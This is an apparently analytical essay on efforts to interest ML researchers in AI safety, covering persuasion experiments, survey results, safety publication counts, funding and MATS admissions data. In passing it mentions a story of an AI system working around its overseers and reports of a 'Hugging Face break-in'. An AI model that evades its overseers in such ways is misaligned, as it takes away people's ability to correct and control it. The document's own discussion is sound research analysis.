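By convention, an experiment should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. This requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.8 × 0.36, or about one point. To have an effect that large, a reading would have to move its average reader from "neutral" to "agree" while the control moved nobody.

Field also had each person's earlier answers, and comparing changes removes some of the variation between people. If the before and after answers have a correlation of 0.7 (an assumed figure), the standard deviation of the change is 1.2 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 0.93, and the smallest effect the experiment would reliably detect falls to about 0.8 of a point.

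| True difference between two passages | Chance of finding it from final answers | Chance of finding it from each person's change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 9% | 11% |
| 0.4 points | 20% | 30% |
| 0.6 points | 38% | 57% |
| 0.8 points | 60% | 82% |
| 1.0 points | 79% | 95% |

A difference of 0.2 would mean, for example, that one reader in five moved up one step. That would be a respectable result for a passage that takes less than five minutes to read, but Field's experiment had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. To detect it reliably, he would have needed about 340 people per passage. At his rate of usable answers, he would have had to email about 17,000 researchers, nearly as many as AI Impacts contacted for its last survey.

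Agreement with one of the most relevant statements, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, also had little room to rise. It already averaged 3.92 out of 5, so the largest possible increase was 1.08 points, barely more than the smallest increase the experiment could detect.

The null result rules out a dramatic effect, such as five minutes with one of these essays changing a typical sceptic's mind. It is compatible with no effect, or with small effects that might add up over a course or a year of reading. The 24 dropouts are a further problem, because if some passages drove away more sceptics than others, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

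The readers' objections resemble those from 2022. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" unsupported by evidence. Another said that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a graph like that, since by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. Advocates would have to show why the trend is likely to continue, because changing the tone doesn't answer this objection.

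Larger experiments on AI researchers are possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked more than 500 of them to imagine working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Support, on a scale from −2 to 2, averaged 0.52 in the control group and −0.60 in the group whose scenario had no safeguards. With about 160 usable answers per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of around 0.4. It did not test safety arguments, and changing the facts of an imaginary case is much easier than changing what someone believes about the real world. But a test of safety arguments with as many participants would show far more than Field's could.

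### An audience at Harvard

A longer presentation had a clearer effect on a different kind of audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then discussed the case with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and Soares took questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of roughly 180 people answered the same questions before and after the event.

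The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
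|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, how much people had already heard made no clear difference to their estimates, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to have kept them from worrying. Those who had heard least raised their estimates most, and ended up with higher ones than people who knew the arguments well. They also became much more confident in their answers. An hour with a persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way.

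The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and the 10 percent they gave in 2024. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. There was no comparison group, some people may have felt they ought to look persuaded, and the speaker helped write up the results. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. So the survey shows that an hour's discussion can shift the opinions of interested members of the public, at least immediately afterwards, but it provides very little evidence about ML researchers.

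### Lessons from a hundred conversations

As a master's and then a doctoral student, Marius Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, counting everything from short chats to talks. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that most were more open than he had expected. They accepted that there was a problem and asked questions, and many wanted to know how they could contribute.

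He found that people took him less seriously if he started with existential risk. Some thought he was using an enormous imaginary disaster to win the argument, or that he was showing off. Starting with a technical problem worked better, such as the difficulty of seeing why a neural network produces a given answer. His poster still mentioned "catastrophic outcomes". When a commenter asked whether that was alarmist, he explained that many conversations did get to existential risk, usually after half an hour on other things. Another commenter worried that leaving out existential risk would preserve the common misunderstanding that AI safety is about fairness or self-driving cars.

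Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convert people and instead tried to explain why some researchers work on safety. He says people responded better to this. It also made him more willing to listen to criticism, because he no longer treated his own belief as settled. This seems a reasonable answer to the dispute over appeal and truth, since someone who only wants to be understood has less reason to hide the argument's weak parts.

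The handful of professors he spoke to were the most dismissive. He suggests three reasons: their status depends on their present field, they had far more experience than he did, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. The third was a reasonable ground for doubt in 2022, though it may be weaker now. Those who took safety seriously tended to expect AI to transform society soon, but he thought his sample was too small to generalise from.

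His most important observation is that even people who agreed that safety was a very big problem, and who knew how they could help, rarely changed what they did afterwards. Many preferred to redescribe their current topic so that it sounded like safety research. Later, when he was talking more to lawmakers and journalists than to academics, he thought that more people were acting on the arguments than before, but "probably still less than 1 in 10".

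These are one man's impressions, without a control group. He also became more senior and more practised over time, so he can't say how much of the warmer reception was due to his choice of words. But his account agrees with Gates's interviews, in which most of those who accepted the alignment argument still declined to work on alignment. A better explanation seems to make researchers more willing to listen and agree, but to have much less effect on whether they work on the problem.

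### Engineering and philosophy

In the passages that Field quotes, Steinhardt describes the two styles that researchers were reacting to as an engineering approach and a philosophy approach. The engineering approach is to start from existing or past ML systems and look for issues that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. The philosophy approach is to think about the limit of very advanced systems, and to accept thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones. Bostrom's paperclip machine is an example of the philosophy approach, while the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is closer to the engineering approach.

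Steinhardt doesn't think engineering is enough. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argues that engineers predict the future by extending trends, but that breaks in trends are themselves a trend. He counts four breaks, around 1995, around 2015, in 2020 and in 2021, and admits that he may have picked examples that suit his argument. In a comment, he guesses that ML researchers normally rely on 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy. He prefers about 70 to 30 and considers a 95 to 5 split unjustifiable in either direction.

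A commenter complained that all the series' evidence for taking philosophy seriously came from engineering. That may be why conference authors liked it so much. It encourages them to think more speculatively, but it supports this with experiments of a kind they already trust.

The style that most researchers like may not be the one that recruits the most people. Ada-Maaria found three ML practitioners who had moved into AI safety, and all three named *Superintelligence*, one of the most philosophical books in the field. Suppose 1,000 researchers read an engineering primer and another 1,000 read a philosophical essay. Most enjoy the primer and five of its readers change their work, while most dislike the essay but ten of its readers change theirs. The essay would have recruited twice as many people but scored far worse in a study like the one by Gates and Burns. It would also have left hundreds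 of researchers with a lower opinion of AI safety, which matters if they later review papers or advise students in the field.

Style probably also affects what recruits work on. A reinforcement learning researcher who comes in through engineering might design better rewards for today's agents. One who comes in through philosophy might study how to train a system on tasks where no human can tell a good answer from a bad one. If Christiano was right that companies will solve the problems that hurt their products anyway, the engineering approach could lead recruits to work where they add least. But recruits who come in through philosophy can spend years on a problem that real systems turn out not to have.

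The choice between the two styles is less stark than in 2022. All eight readings in that study predate ChatGPT. Advocates then needed something like Gates's story about the CEO AI to explain why an AI system might work around its overseers. Today they can share the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, which engineers can examine as they would any other failure.

Repeating the 2022 study could show whether this has made a difference. The experimenters would need to give different researchers different readings, measure their beliefs before and after, and ask each to sketch a safety project they would be willing to start. Judges who didn't know who had read what could sort the sketches by problem, and the experimenters could check a year later whether anyone had started their project.

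## What publishing, hiring and funding records show

Conference proceedings show which projects researchers finish, and they contain more safety work than the surveys and interviews suggest. *Whose Safety?* found 34 safety papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the count was 160.

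The AI Impacts surveys found almost no change in researchers' support for safety work between 2023 and 2024, while the yearly number of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025. The growth is therefore more likely to have come from the work becoming easier to start than from researchers being persuaded that safety matters. After ChatGPT's release, researchers had capable language models to examine, and conferences would obviously want papers on how to break them or understand their inner workings.

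Some of the growth may be existing work relabelled as safety. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and kept those in which safety was at least as important as any other goal. Authors write abstracts to match current interests, and Hobbhahn met many academics who preferred to redescribe their existing topic as safety. The classification left out general reliability work, which limits the problem, but it can't detect other work that has been described in safety terms.

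### Who writes the safety papers

About 600 people probably did technical safety research full time in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. These are rough counts of organisations' staff, and they miss people who do the work under another job title. Far more people have published on the subject. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, defined broadly enough to include robustness and explainability.

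Of those 9,634 authors, 8,401 (87 percent) appear on just one paper in the collection. Some are students or recent arrivals who haven't had time to write a second, and the collection lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Even so, contributing to one safety paper seems fairly common among ML researchers, while specializing in safety is rare. The surveys and interviews mostly missed researchers who have contributed to a safety paper but don't specialize in the field. Safety also looks more neglected if one counts only the 600 than if one counts the thousands who have contributed to a paper.

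The safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* cover a narrow range of subjects. Interpretability accounts for 35 percent of them, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19 percent, and alignment training for 18 percent. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, cover the subjects closest to the field's best-known disaster scenario: scheming, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned).

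The low figure overstates the gap somewhat, because each paper could have only one main subject, and a paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception might count as interpretability. But outsiders can study the popular subjects with openly released models and standard benchmarks, while testing for dangerous capabilities often requires the strongest models, and testers may have good reasons to keep the results private. An ML researcher who does a little safety work therefore tends to choose the work most like ordinary ML, which may not be where one more person would help most.

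### How far safety and ethics researchers work together

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are. They built a network in which a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from a list of safety terms and how many from a list of ethics terms, then labelled each author based on the scores of all their papers. Their main measure, called homophily, is the share of lines that join two people with the same label. They found that it was 83.1 percent, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the two groups were equally large and people chose co-authors regardless of subject.

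Part of that result comes from the method. Suppose two doctoral students have written only two papers, both together and both about jailbreaks. Those papers make both students safety authors, so the link between them almost inevitably counts as a collaboration within safety. Roytburg and Miller checked their figure by shuffling the labels at random, which shows that the clustering isn't chance. But shuffling also removes the agreement that shared papers create, so the check can't show how much of the clustering comes from the method. A stricter test would label each person using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

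The groups also overlap more than the headline suggests. The network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of these authors had used terms from both lists.

The safety and ethics communities depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, so most of this dependence has little to do with either field, because research networks generally have a few prolific people in the middle. The distance between researchers is more convincing evidence that the communities are separate, though the separation is not enormous. Only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels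 are shuffled.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what papers contain and reports a more extreme number, classing 95.4 percent of 3,555 ethics and safety papers as "disengaged". About half the papers came from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field and on how far it combined the two.

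They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who has found a faster way to search for jailbreaks has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Most papers in any two neighbouring fields would probably score as low. The rarer categories are more informative. Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, attacked the other side, and 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two. Safety and ethics researchers seem to quarrel much more in public than in their papers.

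Co-authorship is also a poor measure of influence, because a safety researcher may take an idea from an ethics paper without meeting its authors. Both studies compare safety with ethics, so they cannot show how far safety researchers are cut off from the large majority of ML researchers, who work on neither.

Separation from the social sciences may do more damage to the research itself. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than the others did and collaborated across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so typical technical researchers may be even less interested. *Whose Safety?* reports that about 1 percent of safety papers include a study of people, compared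 with about 10 percent of ethics papers. The separation probably harms oversight research most, because that research needs such studies.

### The complaint that the field is insular

David Krueger's forum post *Publish or perish* is the best-known version of the complaint that safety researchers talk only to one another. He had urged people outside universities to submit their work to ML conferences, and Transformer lists the three reasons they gave for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

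Krueger calls his account a stylised version of a few conversations, so it isn't a survey. In the original, people also give their reasons one at a time. He answers the first by pointing out that strangers might have useful expertise, and the second by suggesting that they learn or hire someone. He hears that nobody has the time only after giving both answers. He wondered afterwards whether not publishing protects people from competition, since anyone interested has to come and talk to them. Several commenters thought this unfair. One suggested that if people were fooling themselves, it was more likely because academic writing is boring and frustrating.

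Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and according to Transformer, working on alignment for a living isn't enough. Krueger thinks the odder claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to dismiss the people who write there. A commenter on his post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had "never heard of the author" and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't connect the text to any code or mathematics, so they couldn't tell whether it was wrong.

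Conference records are evidence against the complaint that the AI safety field refuses to publish. *Whose Safety?* found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences, 1,282 of them in a single year. Mainstream ML and language-processing conferences published 97.1 percent of the safety papers, but they also published 97.5 percent of all the papers in the collection, so safety papers are spread across the ten conferences much as other papers are. The collection didn't include forum posts, so it can't show what share of all safety writing reaches a conference.

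Both things can be true, since ML researchers in universities may have written most of the 1,282 papers while the people Krueger talked to kept posting to the forum. The small number of papers on scheming and control fits that explanation. Krueger also wrote the post in 2023, before most of the growth, and one later commenter saw "significant movement" towards academic publishing over the next two years.

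Safety researchers who avoid conferences usually say review is too slow. Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time for writing. Review in machine learning is also often bad, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked. So many have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice.

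A commenter on Krueger's post who had worked on alignment for two years made the strongest case against aiming for ML conferences. He thought that doing so would cut the amount of research by half or more for some projects, particularly if it changed what people chose to study. Another commenter replied that he was counting the wrong things, because authors do the work of writing a paper while most of the benefit goes to people they will never meet. On this view, authors who weigh only their own effort and benefit will publish too little.

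The complaint about slow review is fair, but it isn't a good reason to leave work in a form that outsiders can't use. Other ML researchers face the same reviewers and delays, and they deal with them by posting a preprint first. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers online before the conference starts. Several of Krueger's commenters also recommended posting preprints. Preprint moderators have turned away some hastily converted forum posts, and a clear paper that cites earlier work can take weeks to write, but that time goes into the clarity and citations that help an unfamiliar reader.

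### Who pays for safety research

Critics who call the field insular also object to how it is funded. Many safety organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to recipients working on advanced AI, including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. A small group of similar donors funds MATS and other training programmes. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and some of its staff came from AI companies or from the organisations that fund and recruit for the field.

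Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article says, and Transformer is an important source here for both the complaint and the figures. The article is quite hard on the community Coefficient Giving supports, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened it, though nobody can tell what an outlet with other funders would have added.

A few funders with similar views could push a field towards their favourite subjects. Hendrycks blamed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability partly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Interpretability is the largest subject at the conferences, but it is also cheap to do and popular with students, which could explain its size without any influence from funders.

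These donors dominate partly because others haven't offered funding. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research. The lack of federal money matters more to a professor than to a programmer at a non-profit, because machine-learning professors usually need grants to pay their doctoral students. A computer vision professor who knows how to win federal grants in that field would have to start again with unfamiliar funders to work on alignment. The $205 million total doesn't show how much went to universities, or how many academics applied and got nothing.

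### Pay, computing and permission to publish

A computer science doctoral student in the United States earns, on average, about a fifth of what OpenAI's median technical employee earns, according to Transformer. That is a good reason to leave a university for a company, but it doesn't show whether safety work pays less than capabilities research, because a company may pay both teams the same. The financial sacrifice is clearest for people who would enter safety work through a training programme. MATS (2026) offers its autumn fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. That is generous for a student, but a senior engineer would take a large pay cut with no guarantee of a job afterwards.

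Limited computing power is a serious obstacle for some safety projects but hardly matters for others. Training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can match, but few safety projects involve training such a model. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, or about $18,000 over the whole fellowship, and evidently expects them to do useful research with it. However much funding researchers have, they can study the inside of a company's unreleased model only if they work for the company or get its permission.

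Transformer reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts. He said they commented mostly on how a paper would look and seldom on whether it was right. This also influenced which projects people started, he said, because they didn't want to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish.

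Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well protected from commercial pressure but suspects that such protection would be harder to get now. This account covers only one company. Academics have reason to take the risk of commercial pressure seriously, because they need publications to get their next job. Someone who spends three years at a company and publishes nothing may find it difficult to return to a university.

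The conference counts also understate how much safety research exists, because companies employ many of the people who study the most capable models and keep some of their work unpublished. The undercount is probably greatest for the subjects that appear least often in the proceedings.

### More applicants than places

The MATS training programme has the most detailed public records of who tries to enter the field. The twentyfold rise in applications that Transformer reports began from very few. MATS's *Summer 2022* says that the programme had 31 fellows that summer. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment by someone at the programme, the admission rate for that round is 33 percent, which implies about 94 applicants. The later figures come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

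| Round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Applications grew more than twelvefold in the first two years and nearly doubled in the next two. The number of people applying has grown more slowly, because some people reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before.

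Admission to MATS is now very competitive. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of those who began an application and about 7 percent of those who finished every stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants, excluding a few duplicates.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
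| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

Many of these people were held back more by a shortage of places than by a lack of interest. The clearest cases are the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who ended up on the waiting list. Others may have been just as capable, because selecting people from applications is unreliable. MATS (2026) reviewed five rounds and found that everything in the application together explained only about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

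Scores on a coding test helped predict who got into MATS, but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. If nearly all of them could code well, small differences in their scores wouldn't matter much. Applicants rejected with low scores might have struggled if they had been admitted.

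Not all of the 2,077 people who didn't get an offer are researchers lost to the field. Some weren't ready, some will get in elsewhere, and some applied for policy work. There seems to be no shortage of people willing to supervise. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. So the limit may be money and space, or the number of mentors MATS considers good enough.

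In MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 round, mentors thought 77 percent of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference, but only 41 percent could get a job offer from a safety team. The fellows named their publication record and funding as their biggest remaining obstacles. A newcomer who follows the advice to skip papers and post on a forum may be at a disadvantage later, because publication record was one of the most consistent signs of a good applicant in the more recent review.

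### Whether experienced researchers have the same problem

MATS describes the field as "talent-constrained" in the same announcements that invite people to compete for a place. A talent shortage and competition for places can coexist if the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can run a project without supervision. The job advertisements fit that explanation. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June. About four (6 percent) were open to people at the start of their careers, and about 32 (46 percent) had a senior title.

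This is a small count from one day, and it leaves out the large AI companies and the jobs that organisations fill through people they know. Still, it suggests that an experienced ML researcher should have much better prospects than a new graduate.

Experienced people also have trouble getting hired. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* (2025) argues that organisations often reject skilled applicants early because they lack "context", which seems to include knowing who the important people in the field are. Context can matter for the work, since someone who has never read about deceptive models may spend months on a test that others have already found useless. But an organisation that checks for familiar names and phrases will also turn away people who could have learned them in two weeks.

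Personal contacts have a similar effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger, who is "literally a random person from the internet". This is reasonable for a team of five, but if every small team does it, a professor with 50 papers in computer vision and no friends in safety will be unknown to all of them. MATS found that references from people at safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection. A newcomer from another part of machine learning is unlikely to have one.

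The scoring rule that MATS used for its experimental track in summer 2026 shows how a sensible preference for relevant experience can work against outsiders. Let R be an applicant's research skills, T their technical skills and S their soft skills. Let r be a measure of relevance, which is 1 if their experience is directly related to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. The score is

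0.50 × r × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

With invented marks out of 100, three applicants might compare like this:

| Applicant | R | r | T | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher, distant subject | 90 | 0.6 | 80 | 70 | 65.5 |
| Equally good researcher, adjacent subject | 90 | 0.85 | 80 | 70 | 76.8 |
| Newcomer with some safety experience | 70 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 |

The researcher from a distant subject scores lower than the newcomer, despite being better at research and technical work. If her subject counted as adjacent, she would score much higher than the newcomer. An ML researcher's score therefore depends heavily on how the reviewers classify ordinary ML. Reinforcement learning is probably adjacent to most safety projects, while medical imaging might not be. The rule may well be right for a ten-week fellowship, which leaves little time to learn a new subject, but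 it would make less sense for a permanent job.

Programmes for experienced people have begun to appear, and they are full too. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that a three-day programme for professionals moving into AI safety received over 700 applications for its first round. The organisers expanded the workshop but still rejected most applicants, including some of the strongest, for lack of room. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) describes interviews with 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had ever made.

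Few of these people seem to be established ML researchers. The 13 had worked in technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications, and an operations manager may fail to get in for reasons that don't apply to a machine-learning professor. The MATS records are a little more informative. The share of applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20 percent in summer 2024 to 28 percent, or over 350 people, in winter 2025–26. It was only 8 percent in summer 2026, but the shares for all education levels in that round add up to just 75 percent, so MATS probably changed how it asked the question or lost some of the answers.

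Hiring records leave out everyone who never applied, so they can't show what would lead those people to work on safety. Even in its busiest round, MATS received only about one application for every nine conference authors on AI Impacts' latest mailing list. If MATS had admitted every applicant, most ML researchers who approve of safety work would still have been doing something else.

An established professor can work on safety without joining the queue. She can give her next doctoral student a safety topic, use an openly released model and send the paper to her usual conference. Many of the 1,282 papers probably came about this way. She still has to pay the student, and if the federal agencies that fund her present work aren't interested, she will have to approach donors who know nobody in her department.
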